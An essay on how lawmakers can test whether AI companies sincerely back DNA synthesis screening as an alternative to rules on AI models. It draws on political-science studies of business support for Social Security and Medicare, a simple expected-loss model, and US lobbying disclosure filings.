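# How to judge whether corporate policy positions on AI risk are sincere

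## The claim to be tested, and what sincerity means for a company

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their investors regularly advise governments on how to keep AI from helping people build weapons. One common recommendation, the materials-first claim, is that governments should control the materials and equipment a weapon-maker needs, and the firms that supply them, but leave AI models alone. For biological weapons, the simplest version of the claim is that governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and not regulate chatbots.

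The claim has serious defenders who don't own an AI company. It is also convenient for an AI company, because it directs lawmakers toward another industry. A lawmaker who hears it from a developer has to judge both whether the claim is correct and whether the company means it. These are separate questions, because a company can make a correct argument for purely tactical reasons or sincerely hold a mistaken one. Biologists and security experts can judge whether the claim is correct, but judging sincerity takes the methods of political science and lobbying research.

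### Why materials matter

Written instructions alone are not enough to make a biological weapon. Whoever wants one has to obtain a live pathogen or a toxin, produce it in quantity and find a way to spread it, which takes equipment, supplies and practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, known for its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, had earlier tried to make biological weapons and failed. *Bio defenseless*, an Air Street Press piece by the AI investor Air Street Capital, recounts how the cult bought land and built fermenters under a trained biologist, but ended up with a vaccine strain of anthrax and sprayers that kept malfunctioning.

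Synthetic DNA offers a way around having to obtain the pathogen. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order and mail it to laboratories for vaccines, diagnostics and ordinary research. In 2017 two Canadian scientists used mail-ordered fragments to recreate horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from IFP, another US think tank, estimates that microbiologists spent $300,000 synthesizing the poliovirus genome in 2002 and that the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

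A chokepoint is a step that nearly every route to a weapon passes through and that few suppliers control. IFP ranks synthetic DNA as the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain, since almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on it. The control that fits this chokepoint is DNA synthesis screening, in which the supplier checks the ordered sequence for signs of a dangerous organism and the customer for red flags. In the freelance essay *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Ben Stewart, a former researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that a majority of suppliers belong to a consortium whose members commit to both checks. He also lists the weaknesses: membership is voluntary, rules differ between countries, and new benchtop machines let laboratories print DNA themselves. If those machines spread, a few suppliers will control less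 and less of the synthetic DNA supply.

CSIS also calls safeguards on AI models a chokepoint, though models fit the definition less well than DNA does. Few companies train the most capable models, but a plotter can manage without them, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can run it with the safeguards removed. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *US-China biorisk cooperation* treats the spread of open weights as a further reason to strengthen the DNA chokepoint. So there is a respectable case for materials-first policy, and a company's support for it is not by itself a reason to doubt the company's sincerity.

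### Instead of model rules, or alongside them

Model rules are legal duties on the developers of AI systems, such as testing, safeguards, disclosure or liability. Someone who makes a substitute claim offers control of materials instead of model rules, while someone who makes a complement claim offers both. The difference matters to a lawmaker, who gives up model rules by accepting a substitute claim but not by accepting a complement claim.

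Dean W. Ball, an independent writer who later served as an AI adviser in the Trump administration, made the clearest substitute claim about biological weapons. In an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target." He cited RAND's recent finding of no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a language model and plans they made with the internet alone. He also argued that rules on AI would be hard to enforce, because software spreads the way knowledge does and a legal threshold set at today's level of computing power becomes outdated as smaller models catch up. Terrorists will not comply, he reasoned, so a rule that actually bound everyone would require the government to purge open models and datasets from the internet. Laboratory equipment is physical and specialized, and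 Ball argued that governments can regulate it strictly without intruding on speech or inquiry. His alternatives included export controls on synthesis machines, mandatory screening, and identity checks on the customers of data centers and automated laboratories.

This argument's claim about evidence has held up less well than its claim about enforcement. CSIS reports that by April 2025, researchers had found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Recalling published software is still just as hard.

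Companies' own statements are vaguer than Ball's essay. Many date from early 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked the public how to treat AI models with openly available weights. It received more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024). Meta (2024), which publishes the weights of its Llama models, made an argument structured like a substitute claim, but about phishing emails. Meta argued that criminals can write a deceptive email without a language model, and that the harm comes only when the recipient acts on it. Meta said countermeasures "should forgo LLM access restrictions" and should include protections such as multifactor authentication, which work however the attacker wrote the email. The same argument with a pathogen in place of the email and DNA screening in place of authentication would be the materials-first claim. Meta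 did not extend its phishing argument to pathogens, and elsewhere in the comment it described hiring outside experts to test its models for chemical and biological risks.

In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, Stability AI (2024) told the agency that there was limited evidence for basing new model duties on chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The company, which makes open image and language models, described four lines of defense against misuse, none of which covers DNA suppliers: developers, businesses that deploy models, laws that bind users, and online platforms. Air Street Capital came closer to a full materials-first position. It argued that model scale and computing power are poor proxies for biological risk, and doubted that anyone with the laboratory skills, facilities and reagents for an attack would need a chatbot. But when Air Street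 Press listed another organization's proposals, including universal DNA synthesis screening, it said some of them might be drastic or disproportionate for now, without specifying which.

A company that points to physical barriers but asks nobody to strengthen them is opposing rules on AI models without recommending an alternative, so there is little else in its position to test.

In a comment of March 27, OpenAI (2024) did name an alternative, and offered it as a complement. The company wrote that protection against AI-accelerated biological threats "may involve solutions totally unrelated to AI," such as better screening of synthetic DNA and RNA. It also said that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk and mitigate any high risk before release. But OpenAI presented this as what developers should do, not as something the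 law should require, and it praised the government's voluntary approach. This is a weak complement claim, because OpenAI paired screening with developers' self-restraint and did not say whether it would accept screening together with binding model rules.

The agency went on to recommend that the government monitor the risks of open models and not restrict them immediately, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Support for regulation can be as tactical as opposition to it, and both sides' motives came under suspicion in that debate. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the agency to distrust sweeping claims about the dangers of open models, especially those from AI companies that wanted protection from competitors, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

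### Three senses of sincerity

People who call a company sincere may mean that its leaders believe the claim is true. They may instead mean that the company would rather see the alternative become law than have no new rule, or that it will act on the claim even to its own disadvantage.

The everyday sense of sincerity, believing what one says, is the least useful one here. A company's biosecurity researchers, chief executive, lobbyists and investors can hold different opinions about the same sentence in a submission, and no outsider can observe any of them. Belief also predicts action less well than one might expect, because an executive can be convinced that screening works and still not want to spend a day lobbying for it.

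A company can also want screening for reasons that have little to do with its views about biology. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that updated federal screening rules would assure the leading AI laboratories that downstream biological risks are under control, and warned that developers could face lawsuits if someone used a model to build a bioweapon. A developer that wants screening to reduce its own legal exposure has a selfish preference, but for a lawmaker's purposes it is sincere, because it does not depend on the threat of a stricter rule. The four tests therefore examine preference and costly action, not belief.

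Preference is easier to handle with some notation. Let N stand for no new rule, S for a screening mandate and M for model rules, and let U be how much the company values each outcome. A sincere position on screening means

U(S) > U(N),

whatever the company thinks of M. A strategic position is one that the company takes to avoid something worse, to gain access or to win concessions, without wanting the policy for itself. In the case that matters most here, the ranking is

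U(N) > U(S) > U(M).

While M looks likely, sincere and strategic companies both testify in favor of S, possibly in identical words. If M is no longer a realistic prospect, the sincere company still asks for S, while the strategic company goes back to preferring N.

Many AI developers may be nearly indifferent between S and N, because DNA suppliers would do the screening and, with their customers, bear most of the cost. An AI developer can therefore truly prefer S to N, but only weakly. Willingness to bear a cost counts as a separate sense of sincerity because it measures how strong the preference is.

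### Revealed preference and diagnostic evidence

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what an actor's choices, rather than its statements, show about what it wants. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in the 1930s to describe consumers. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she prefers the one she bought. Companies make comparable choices with money, staff time, political favors and concessions.

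Suppose a company spends an amount c on lobbying for a screening mandate, and the lobbying raises the probability of the mandate by Δp. If the company gains nothing else from the effort, the spending makes sense only when

Δp × (U(S) − U(N)) > c.

A company that knowingly spends $1 million to raise the odds by two percentage points must value the mandate at more than $50 million. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The trouble is the condition that the company gains nothing else. If the same lobbying also lowers the probability of model rules by Δq, the company's expected gain becomes

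Δp × (U(S) − U(N)) + Δq × (U(N) − U(M)).

The benefit of warding off model rules can be large enough to justify the spending even if the company would dislike a screening mandate. So this is clear evidence that the company favors screening only when the spending does nothing to ward off model rules, either because nobody is proposing them or because the company accepts them too.

Evidence suggests that a company is sincere if we are more likely to see it when the company is sincere than when the company is strategic. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities. An observer should multiply their starting odds that the company is sincere by that ratio.

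Perhaps 95 percent of sincere companies would publicly support screening while model rules were pending, and 90 percent of strategic companies would too. The ratio of the two is about 1.06, so a public statement of support would move an observer who began at even odds from 50 percent to about 51. If 60 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of strategic ones would still be lobbying for screening a year after the model rules had failed, the ratio is 6, and continued lobbying would move the same observer from 50 percent to about 86. If the company stops lobbying, the ratio is 40 to 90, and the observer falls to about 31 percent. These percentages are invented, and people would argue about them in a real case, but estimating them forces an accuser or a defender to state how the other kind of company would have behaved.

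Much of what people cite in these arguments fails this test, including OpenAI's endorsement of screening in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had already called for better screening, as OpenAI noted, so the company risked almost nothing by agreeing, and a strategic company would have had good reason to do the same. Whether a company profits from its position doesn't settle the question either, because sincere companies profit from their positions too.

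### The four tests, and why lawmakers need them

The tests rely on events that would occur at different rates in sincere and strategic companies. In the record test, an analyst compares a company's public statements with its lobbying filings, private submissions and trade association activity. In the jurisdiction test, the analyst compares the company's positions on similar rules in different legislatures at about the same time. In the acceptance test, the analyst checks whether the company will fund, lobby for or carry the cost of the alternative it recommends. In the reversal test, the analyst checks whether the company still supports the alternative after the rule it was trying to avoid has failed.

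Sincerity matters to a lawmaker because a strategic ally may stop helping once it has what it wants. On the day of a vote, its support counts as much as a sincere ally's, and legislatures often pass useful laws with help from companies that misstate their preferences, whether from fear of a harsher rule or for other reasons. But suppose a sponsor drops a bill on model rules in return for industry support on screening. The companies are free of the risk from that bill the same day, while the screening mandate still has to pass. After that, the mandate needs a budget, technical standards and inspectors. It also needs regular revision, because AI tools can design sequences that a fixed list of known pathogens will miss. A strategic company has no reason to work for any of this, and if it leaves early, the lawmaker may end up with neither law.

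That risk became more concrete in 2026, when an open letter and bills addressed mandatory DNA screening. A lawmaker who cannot tell which kind of ally she has can still protect herself by getting screening enacted and funded before she gives up the model rules. If the company has said the two measures complement each other, she can put both in one bill and see whether the company still supports her.

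## Why companies back policies they do not want

Employers' organizations in the United States have often endorsed new social programs shortly before Congress passed them. Political scientists have argued for years over whether these organizations sincerely supported the programs, and so helped build the American welfare state, or were losing a fight and trying to limit the damage. Their methods also apply to an AI company that endorses DNA screening while a bill on rules for AI models is pending.

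### Reluctant support in the New Deal

In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson asked how to tell a genuine preference from "reluctant acquiescence in light of a weak political position," a difficulty they named the problem of preferences. Lobbyists anticipate what other people will do, so a group that expects to lose asks for the best it thinks it can get instead of what it wants. Its stated position therefore depends on its political strength as well as its wishes, and an observer needs outside information to separate the two.

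Winning a vote can also be a poor sign that a group got what it wanted. Hacker and Pierson place the possible policies along a line, with one group favoring the left end and its rival the right. Congress considers only a few neighboring options at a time. If it chooses between two options near the right end and picks the one slightly further left, the group favoring the left end wins the vote, but its rival has won the more important contest over which options Congress considers. Similarly, an AI company could lose every argument about the details of DNA screening and still do well, as long as nobody is discussing model rules anymore.

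The main example is the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age insurance and pushed the states into unemployment insurance. Some historians credit business leaders with shaping it, partly because five employers sat on an official advisory council. One of the five, Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, later estimated that only about 5 percent of employers favored anything like it. Others cooperated because they thought some law was inevitable. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), told a private group of employers that the government's business advisers almost unanimously thought they should oppose unemployment insurance, yet "their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in." He added that he wouldn't want anyone to repeat his remarks.

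Lund's account is unusually good evidence because he was describing his allies' tactics to people who shared his interests. In public, business representatives of the same period sounded much friendlier to the Act. They praised the idea of social security, then attacked the details and asked Congress to delay the bill or break it up. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, believed they were trying to defeat most of it.

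The Yale political scientist Peter Swenson reads this history differently. In *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), he asks how New Deal Democrats, who depended on capitalists for money, could pass landmark social insurance in the 1930s if a weak labor movement explains why American social policy lagged behind Europe's. He answers that some capitalists stood to gain. Large firms that already paid for pensions and other benefits could compete better if the state took over those costs or imposed similar ones on smaller rivals. He argues that reformers designed the Social Security Act expecting such firms to come to support it. He also points out that businesses voiced support for welfare programs in private letters and meetings, where they had less reason to pose for the public.

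Employers came to accept Social Security, but Hacker and Pierson object that acceptance after the fact has several possible causes. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, 17.3 percent of executives wanted to repeal the program, 24.3 percent wanted to keep it, and a clear majority wanted to modify it. Many employers had concluded that they couldn't undo it. Others had redesigned their own pension plans around the federal benefit, so that increasing it now saved them money. In those cases the law had changed what employers wanted, so their later support is weak evidence of what they wanted in 1935. Witte thought at the time that unemployment insurance could probably pass "whether a single employer is for it or not," which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reformers needed employers' approval.

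### Five ways to misstate a preference

In *The "Problem of Preferences"*, Broockman (2012) gives four reasons why someone who cares only about policy might still misstate what they want, and a fifth in a note.

The most familiar strategy is overstating support for a feasible outcome. A company backs a policy it likes less than the status quo because the policy is more likely to prevail and is less bad than what would otherwise pass. Broockman's example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Many drug companies supported it in exchange for concessions, though they appear not to have favored the law even with those concessions. An AI company that dislikes all regulation but expects a strict law on models would have the same reason to endorse DNA screening.

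Organizations also trade support for access. Political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations, give much more to members of whichever party controls Congress. When control changes hands, their money moves too. Hundreds of committees are unlikely to have changed their opinion of the candidates at the same moment, and they are paying for meetings with people in power. A company might endorse a screening bill for a similar reason, to be included when congressional staff draft other legislation.

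Some positions make sense only in the long run, because a law changes later politics. Some of the designers of Social Security didn't much like the payroll tax as policy, but they funded the program with it so that workers would regard the benefits as theirs and defend them. A company could likewise accept a modest federal law now, hoping that lawmakers will consider the problem dealt with and lose interest in a broader law.

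Companies may also oppose a policy they would accept, in order to win concessions. In 2010 liberal Democrats in Congress threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act unless it included a public insurance plan, although they preferred the Act without one to no Act at all. Swenson compares such holdouts to a customer who hides his enthusiasm from a car dealer in the hope of a lower price. Discounting only friendly statements would therefore miss some strategic behavior. A developer that testifies against a model bill may privately prefer it to no bill and be holding out for better terms, such as federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state rules.

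Broockman discusses audience effects only in a note because they concern something other than policy. They occur when an actor takes a position to satisfy people who are watching, such as voters or the members of an association. For an AI company, the audience might be its own researchers, some of whom care a great deal about biological risk, or customers who want to see that it takes the subject seriously. Such a position can outlast the threat of regulation, as long as the audience keeps watching.

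### How business came to back a Medicare bill

Broockman's test case is Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans over 65. Business groups opposed it for years, but several spoke in favor of something like it a few months before it became law. He went through the archives of the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, then the two most prominent business organizations in Washington, along with congressmen's papers and President Johnson's recorded telephone calls.

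By 1960 opponents of health insurance for the elderly could see that liberals were gaining strength in Congress and that some version would eventually pass. The American Medical Association, which represented doctors, joined business groups in promoting a smaller program. Congress enacted it that year as Kerr-Mills, which helped states pay for the medical care of elderly people who could not afford it. Its promoters hoped it would head off demand for the larger plan, Medicare, but it provided care in only a few states, and the unions kept campaigning. John F. Kennedy, running for president, noticed that Medicare drew some of the loudest applause at his rallies.

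Over the next four years NAM and the Chamber fought every proposal to go further. In 1963 the Chamber published briefs denying there was any crisis in health care for the elderly. In January 1964 its witness, Karl Schlotterbeck, told a House committee that over 90 percent of the elderly had some protection and that the remaining problem would pass on its own. Broockman puts the share with health insurance of any kind at 38 percent. As late as September 1964, NAM told its field staff to have companies urge every member of the House to stand firm against Medicare.

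Johnson's landslide in November 1964 weakened the opposition to Medicare on the House Ways and Means Committee. Three of the program's most dependable opponents there lost their seats, and a new House rule widened the Democrats' margin on the committee from 15–10 to 17–8. Wilbur Mills, the conservative Democrat who chaired the committee and had blocked Medicare, decided it was time to pass it. Later that month NAM told a meeting of corporate leaders that it could count on only two committee members to oppose the program. It urged its members to support a Republican alternative so that, if Medicare was going to pass anyway, they could "at least" argue for separate financing.

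The alternative came from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican. Until the election Byrnes had argued that existing programs were enough. In February 1964 his aide David West had scolded Republican colleagues for introducing their own bills, because doing so implied that existing law was inadequate. After the election Byrnes wrote a bill that would have let elderly people buy federal insurance for doctors' visits as well as hospital stays, at a price the poorest could not have paid. "Opposition to Medicare is not enough," he told Republicans in a January 1965 memo, and in an interview two years later he recalled that the election had settled the matter. The AMA meanwhile drafted Eldercare, a plan for state-run aid to the poor built on Kerr-Mills, and spent nearly $1 million advertising it.

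Business witnesses changed their testimony as well. In May 1965 Schlotterbeck told the Senate that some of the retired elderly did have trouble paying for hospital care, and recommended larger cash benefits. Leslie Dikovics of the Council of State Chambers of Commerce had told the House in 1964 that voluntary insurance was taking care of the problem, but he now endorsed "full and complete medical care" for elderly people who could not reasonably pay for it. Both men had denied the need for a federal program sixteen months earlier, and Broockman finds no sudden change in the economy that could explain the difference. NAM was also still sending its members pamphlets against Medicare, and in February 1965 it urged them to lobby the House to stop it. Someone who read only the 1965 hearings would miss this evidence and conclude that these organizations wanted a federal program.

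The tactic backfired. On March 2, 1965, the committee met in closed session to choose between the administration's hospital insurance, the Byrnes plan and Eldercare. Mills proposed enacting all three. Hospital insurance became Medicare Part A, the Byrnes plan became Part B, and Eldercare's aid for the poor became Medicaid. According to one observer, Byrnes "just sat there with his mouth open." The minutes show him struggling to argue against a bill that contained his own ideas. An AMA official later said he had never expected to spend millions on advertising to expand the bill. Johnson signed the bill on July 30.

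Mills may also have misstated his preference. Broockman thinks Mills probably tripled the size of Medicare partly to forestall demand for universal health insurance, though he acknowledges that Mills's motives are uncertain. If Broockman is right, Mills expanded a welfare program to shape later politics even though he was no enthusiast for the welfare state.

### Associations and the companies behind them

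Swenson first presented Medicare as a case of business support. He relied partly on a private letter that M. E. Feary, NAM's supervisor of employee benefits, sent to Byrnes in February 1965. It listed five features of the Byrnes plan that industry could strongly support, such as voluntary participation and financing separate from Social Security. Broockman replies that all five describe how the plan compares with the administration's bill, not with having no law. He likens the letter to one from a patient asking a dentist for a less painful root canal. The patient doesn't want a root canal, but has no need to say so. A private letter can therefore mislead a historian as badly as a speech, because the writer leaves out what the recipient already knows.

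In *Misrepresented Interests*, Swenson (2018) replied that large and powerful corporations gave Medicare a good deal of support, that this support was "genuine, not strategic," and that the official positions of national associations are weak evidence of what companies think. He argued that NAM had links to the far-right John Birch Society and spoke for only part of American industry. Companies with generous retiree health plans stood to gain if the government took over the bills. In July 1964, the autoworkers' union estimated what Medicare could save the three big carmakers. Swenson also disputed that Feary was stating NAM's official position, and he denied that fear of a worse alternative could explain the change of tone, since Congress was not considering one.

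Some of these objections are stronger than others. The letter's wording supports Swenson on Feary, who wrote that he "personally" believed industry could support the plan. But if Feary wasn't speaking for NAM, the letter is also poor evidence that NAM's members wanted the Byrnes plan. The claim that there was no worse alternative works only as an objection about why business would support the final law. NAM was supporting the Byrnes plan, and the administration's bill was the worse alternative to that plan. Swenson's point about who speaks for business is harder to answer. Broockman had conceded in 2012 that the associations might not represent all companies, and an official position can be tactical, sincere or the work of the most active members.

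Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, responded to Swenson by looking for companies and local associations that had really changed their minds. Swenson had cited a 1965 joint statement in which 37 state manufacturers' associations asked Congress for changes to the Medicare bill without objecting to its purpose, design or financing. Broockman found that one signatory, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" before the House in 1964 and opposed it in any form. He also searched state newspapers and the Congressional Record for the 22 state chambers of commerce that had not joined the others in opposition, and found no evidence that any had supported the program. Swenson had also cited the many executives who backed Johnson in 1964. But unions backed Johnson too, and they disagreed with business on many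 policies, so an executive's support for Johnson does not show support for Medicare.

General Motors' position on Medicare remains hard to interpret. Byrnes recalled in 1967 that GM, or perhaps large companies in general, had thought "maybe" they would come out ahead in the long run. Broockman finds this answer too vague to rely on. He adds that GM might have played down its dislike of Medicare so that Byrnes would focus on bills that threatened business more, such as a proposed change to labor law.

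That last suggestion is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and it shows a weakness in the whole approach. If an analyst can explain away every statement of support as strategy, no statement could ever count as sincere. Swenson calls the appeal to strategy a "device" for discounting business support, and when used carelessly, it is one. To fairly accuse a company of insincerity, an analyst has to show that it took a different position when it had less reason to pretend.

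### Tracing a position across time and audiences

Hacker and Pierson recommend working out an actor's interests from theory before looking at what it said. That would work well if scholars could agree on the interests, but Swenson and his critics dispute whether Social Security and Medicare served large employers. *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006), by the sociologist Walter Korpi, a critic of employer-centered histories, divides employers into protagonists, consenters and antagonists. As Broockman summarizes Korpi's rule, an analyst can assume that those who initiate a proposal want it. Medicare is a strong counterexample, since the program's opponents initiated Kerr-Mills, the Byrnes plan and Eldercare. Similarly, being the first to propose DNA screening doesn't show that an AI company wants it.

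Broockman suggests comparing a company's stated position before and after political circumstances change. We would expect businesses to speak kindly of Medicare after the 1964 election whether or not they were sincere, so their positions in the months before it are more informative. If companies wanted a federal program because it suited their interests, at least some of them should have asked for one while it was still unlikely to pass. NAM and the Chamber instead opposed one.

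One can also compare what someone says to different audiences in the same period. Mills spoke to many business groups in Arkansas between 1962 and 1965 and almost never brought up Medicare. In November 1965, he toured local chambers of commerce to take credit for a productive session of Congress, but did not mention Medicare, the best-known law he had written. To a Kiwanis convention and a Lions Club, which Broockman classes as elderly groups, he stressed that some program was necessary. Mills evidently did not think businessmen wanted to hear about Medicare. This is evidence of what one well-placed politician believed business wanted, so it is weaker than evidence from the businesses themselves.

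A company that changes its position isn't necessarily acting strategically, because circumstances can alter what it wants as well as what it can get. Broockman considers the Great Depression a poor test because it weakened business politically and may have changed its economic interests at the same time. Medicare is a cleaner case because only the votes changed. AI policy is closer to the Depression case. Between 2024 and 2026 the political threat to developers shifted several times, but so did the evidence on what their models could do, such as o3's results against expert virologists. A developer that began to support screening in that period might have been responding to the threat of a bill or to the test results. To tell which, an analyst needs dates and, ideally, a period when only the political threat or only the evidence changed.

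### A worked example

A small model shows when a strategic company should drop its support. Possible rules lie on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest rule). A bill on AI models is at 80 and a DNA screening mandate at 30. Each company has an ideal point on the scale, and its loss from any outcome is the distance between the two. The company can oppose both measures or back the screening mandate, and it picks whichever gives the smaller expected loss. The numbers are illustrative.

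Under a strong threat, a firm that wants no rules at all backs the mandate because doing so lowers its expected loss. It loses 80 if the bill passes and 30 if the mandate passes. If it opposes both measures, the bill has a 0.7 chance of passing and there is a 0.3 chance that nothing passes, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 80 = 56. If it backs the mandate, the chances are 0.1 for the bill, 0.7 for the mandate and 0.2 for nothing, so its expected loss is 0.1 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 29.

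Under a weak threat, the bill has only a 0.1 chance of passing if the same firm opposes both measures. If the firm backs the mandate, the bill has a 0.02 chance and the mandate 0.3. The firm's expected loss is then 8 if it opposes both and 10.6 if it backs the mandate. The bill is already unlikely to pass, so the firm's support would mostly help pass a mandate it doesn't want.

| Firm's ideal point | Threat | Loss if it opposes both | Loss if it backs the mandate | What it does |
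|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | strong | 56 | 29 | backs the mandate |
| 0 | weak | 8 | 10.6 | drops the mandate |
| 30 | strong | 44 | 11 | backs the mandate |
| 30 | weak | 32 | 21.4 | backs the mandate |

A firm whose ideal is the mandate itself backs it both times, so the two firms part ways only under the weak threat.

The separation is less neat for firms in between. A firm whose ideal is 10 would rather have no rule than the mandate, since it is 10 away from no rule and 20 away from the mandate, so its support is strategic. Yet under the weak threat it loses 16 by opposing and 14.2 by backing, so it still backs the mandate. In this example, firms stop backing the mandate only when their ideal is below about 6. The line between strategic and sincere support is 15, halfway between no rule and the mandate, and firms divide there only when the bill has no chance of passing.

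The result also depends on where the mandate sits on the scale. Screening would cost AI developers little, so many of them may place the mandate nearer 5 than 30. At 5, a firm that wants no rules loses 8 by opposing the mandate under the weak threat and only 3.1 by backing it. Even a small remaining risk of model rules is then reason enough for the firm to keep backing the mandate. Such a firm will not withdraw its support until the threat is almost gone, so its support before then is only weak evidence that it is sincere.

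Byrnes's experience suggests that a sponsor may accept the alternative and still keep the original bill. Suppose that, under the strong threat, half of the mandate's 0.7 chance becomes a chance of a combined law, with a loss of 100. The firm that wants no rules then loses 53.5 by backing the mandate, only slightly less than the 56 it loses by opposing. If the combined law accounts for more than about 55 percent of the 0.7 chance, the firm does better to oppose everything. A strategic firm therefore has good reason to insist that screening replace model rules, while a firm content with both has no need to.

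## Comparing public statements with lobbying records

Broockman could compare what business groups told Congress about Medicare with what they told their own members because the groups' archives had since been opened. Nobody outside the AI companies has a similar archive for the debates of the 2020s, so checking their public statements has to start with the documents the law requires them to publish. In the United States, the main one is a quarterly form called the LD-2.

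### What an LD-2 contains

A company whose own staff lobby the federal government must register once its lobbying costs pass $16,000 a quarter, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), and must then file a report called an LD-2 every quarter. An outside lobbying firm files a separate LD-2 for each client. The first page of the company's own report names the client and gives a single spending figure, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000 that covers staff time, overhead, outside firms and the share of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. A separate page for each general subject, chosen from a list of codes, gives the specific issues, any bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists involved.

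The lobbying disclosure form has no line for which side a company took. A filer gives a bill's number, its title and the sections of interest, according to the line-by-line instructions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*. Two companies could fill in that line identically even if one spent three months trying to remove a section and the other spent them defending it.

The form also has no place to divide the money among issues. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the Substack writer cainhillier cites a late 2024 report on $60,000 that Microsoft paid an outside lobbying firm. One entry covers artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chain security, platform liability, privacy and government surveillance. Readers can't tell whether AI took up most of those conversations or only a small part of one.

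The form omits some activity. When a chief executive flies to Washington to meet officials, this adds to the company's total, but the company doesn't list him by name if he spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying. Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions, a company leaves out most lobbying of state governments and the cost of grassroots lobbying, such as advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. A company that uses the tax code's definitions has to include both. Two companies' totals may therefore cover different activities.

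### Reading one filing

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on January 20, covers the last three months of 2025. The company reported $890,000 in expenses and entered the following:

| General subject | Specific issues listed | Contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office | 4 |
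| Copyright, patents and trademarks | Artificial intelligence, copyright | Senate, House | 2 |
| Science and technology | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce, Labor | 4 |

An analyst can conclude from these records that OpenAI lobbied both chambers of Congress and the White House about AI that autumn, also approached the Commerce and Labor departments, and cared enough about copyright to report it under a separate code. The records don't show what OpenAI wanted on any of these subjects.

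The report names no bill. House guidance requires filers who lobbied on a bill to give its number and describe the issue well enough for the public to understand it from the report alone. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed these subjects without reference to particular bills or whether it is less specific than the guidance requires. Other filings for OpenAI are more detailed but still don't state the company's position. For example, the entry for one OpenAI lobbying engagement in a database kept by the news organization ProPublica lists four bills, but not whether OpenAI wanted any of them to pass.

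Biosecurity does not appear in the report either. But "artificial intelligence" is broad enough to cover a conversation about DNA synthesis screening, so the absence of the word is weak evidence that none took place.

To infer from lobbying that a company strongly wants a policy, an analyst needs to know the minimum it spent on that policy. The report gives only a maximum. OpenAI spent no more than about $890,000 lobbying for DNA screening in those months, and may have spent nothing. A minimum could come from the fees of a lobbying firm that the company hired to work on only one bill.

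### How much lobbying there is

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Public Citizen, uses House disclosures from 2020 to 2025 to count the people who lobby on AI. It counts a lobbyist for a given year if at least one of their reports that year mentions artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers, or a variant or one of a few related terms. By this measure there were 3,570 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Nine in ten matched on AI itself. There were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client in 2025, and in 82 percent of them the client was a corporation or corporate trade group.

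This method misses some lobbying and overstates the rest. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure" may well have been discussing data centers, which their search would have missed. The search also counts a tax lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Searches for narrower subjects have worse problems. When cainhillier searched for federal preemption, nearly all the filings from before mid-2025 concerned banks and other financial institutions. "Safety" matched both online child protection and the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

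OpenAI and Anthropic both reported record lobbying spending in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for the first quarter, Quartz (2026) for the second, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
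|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It remains well behind Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

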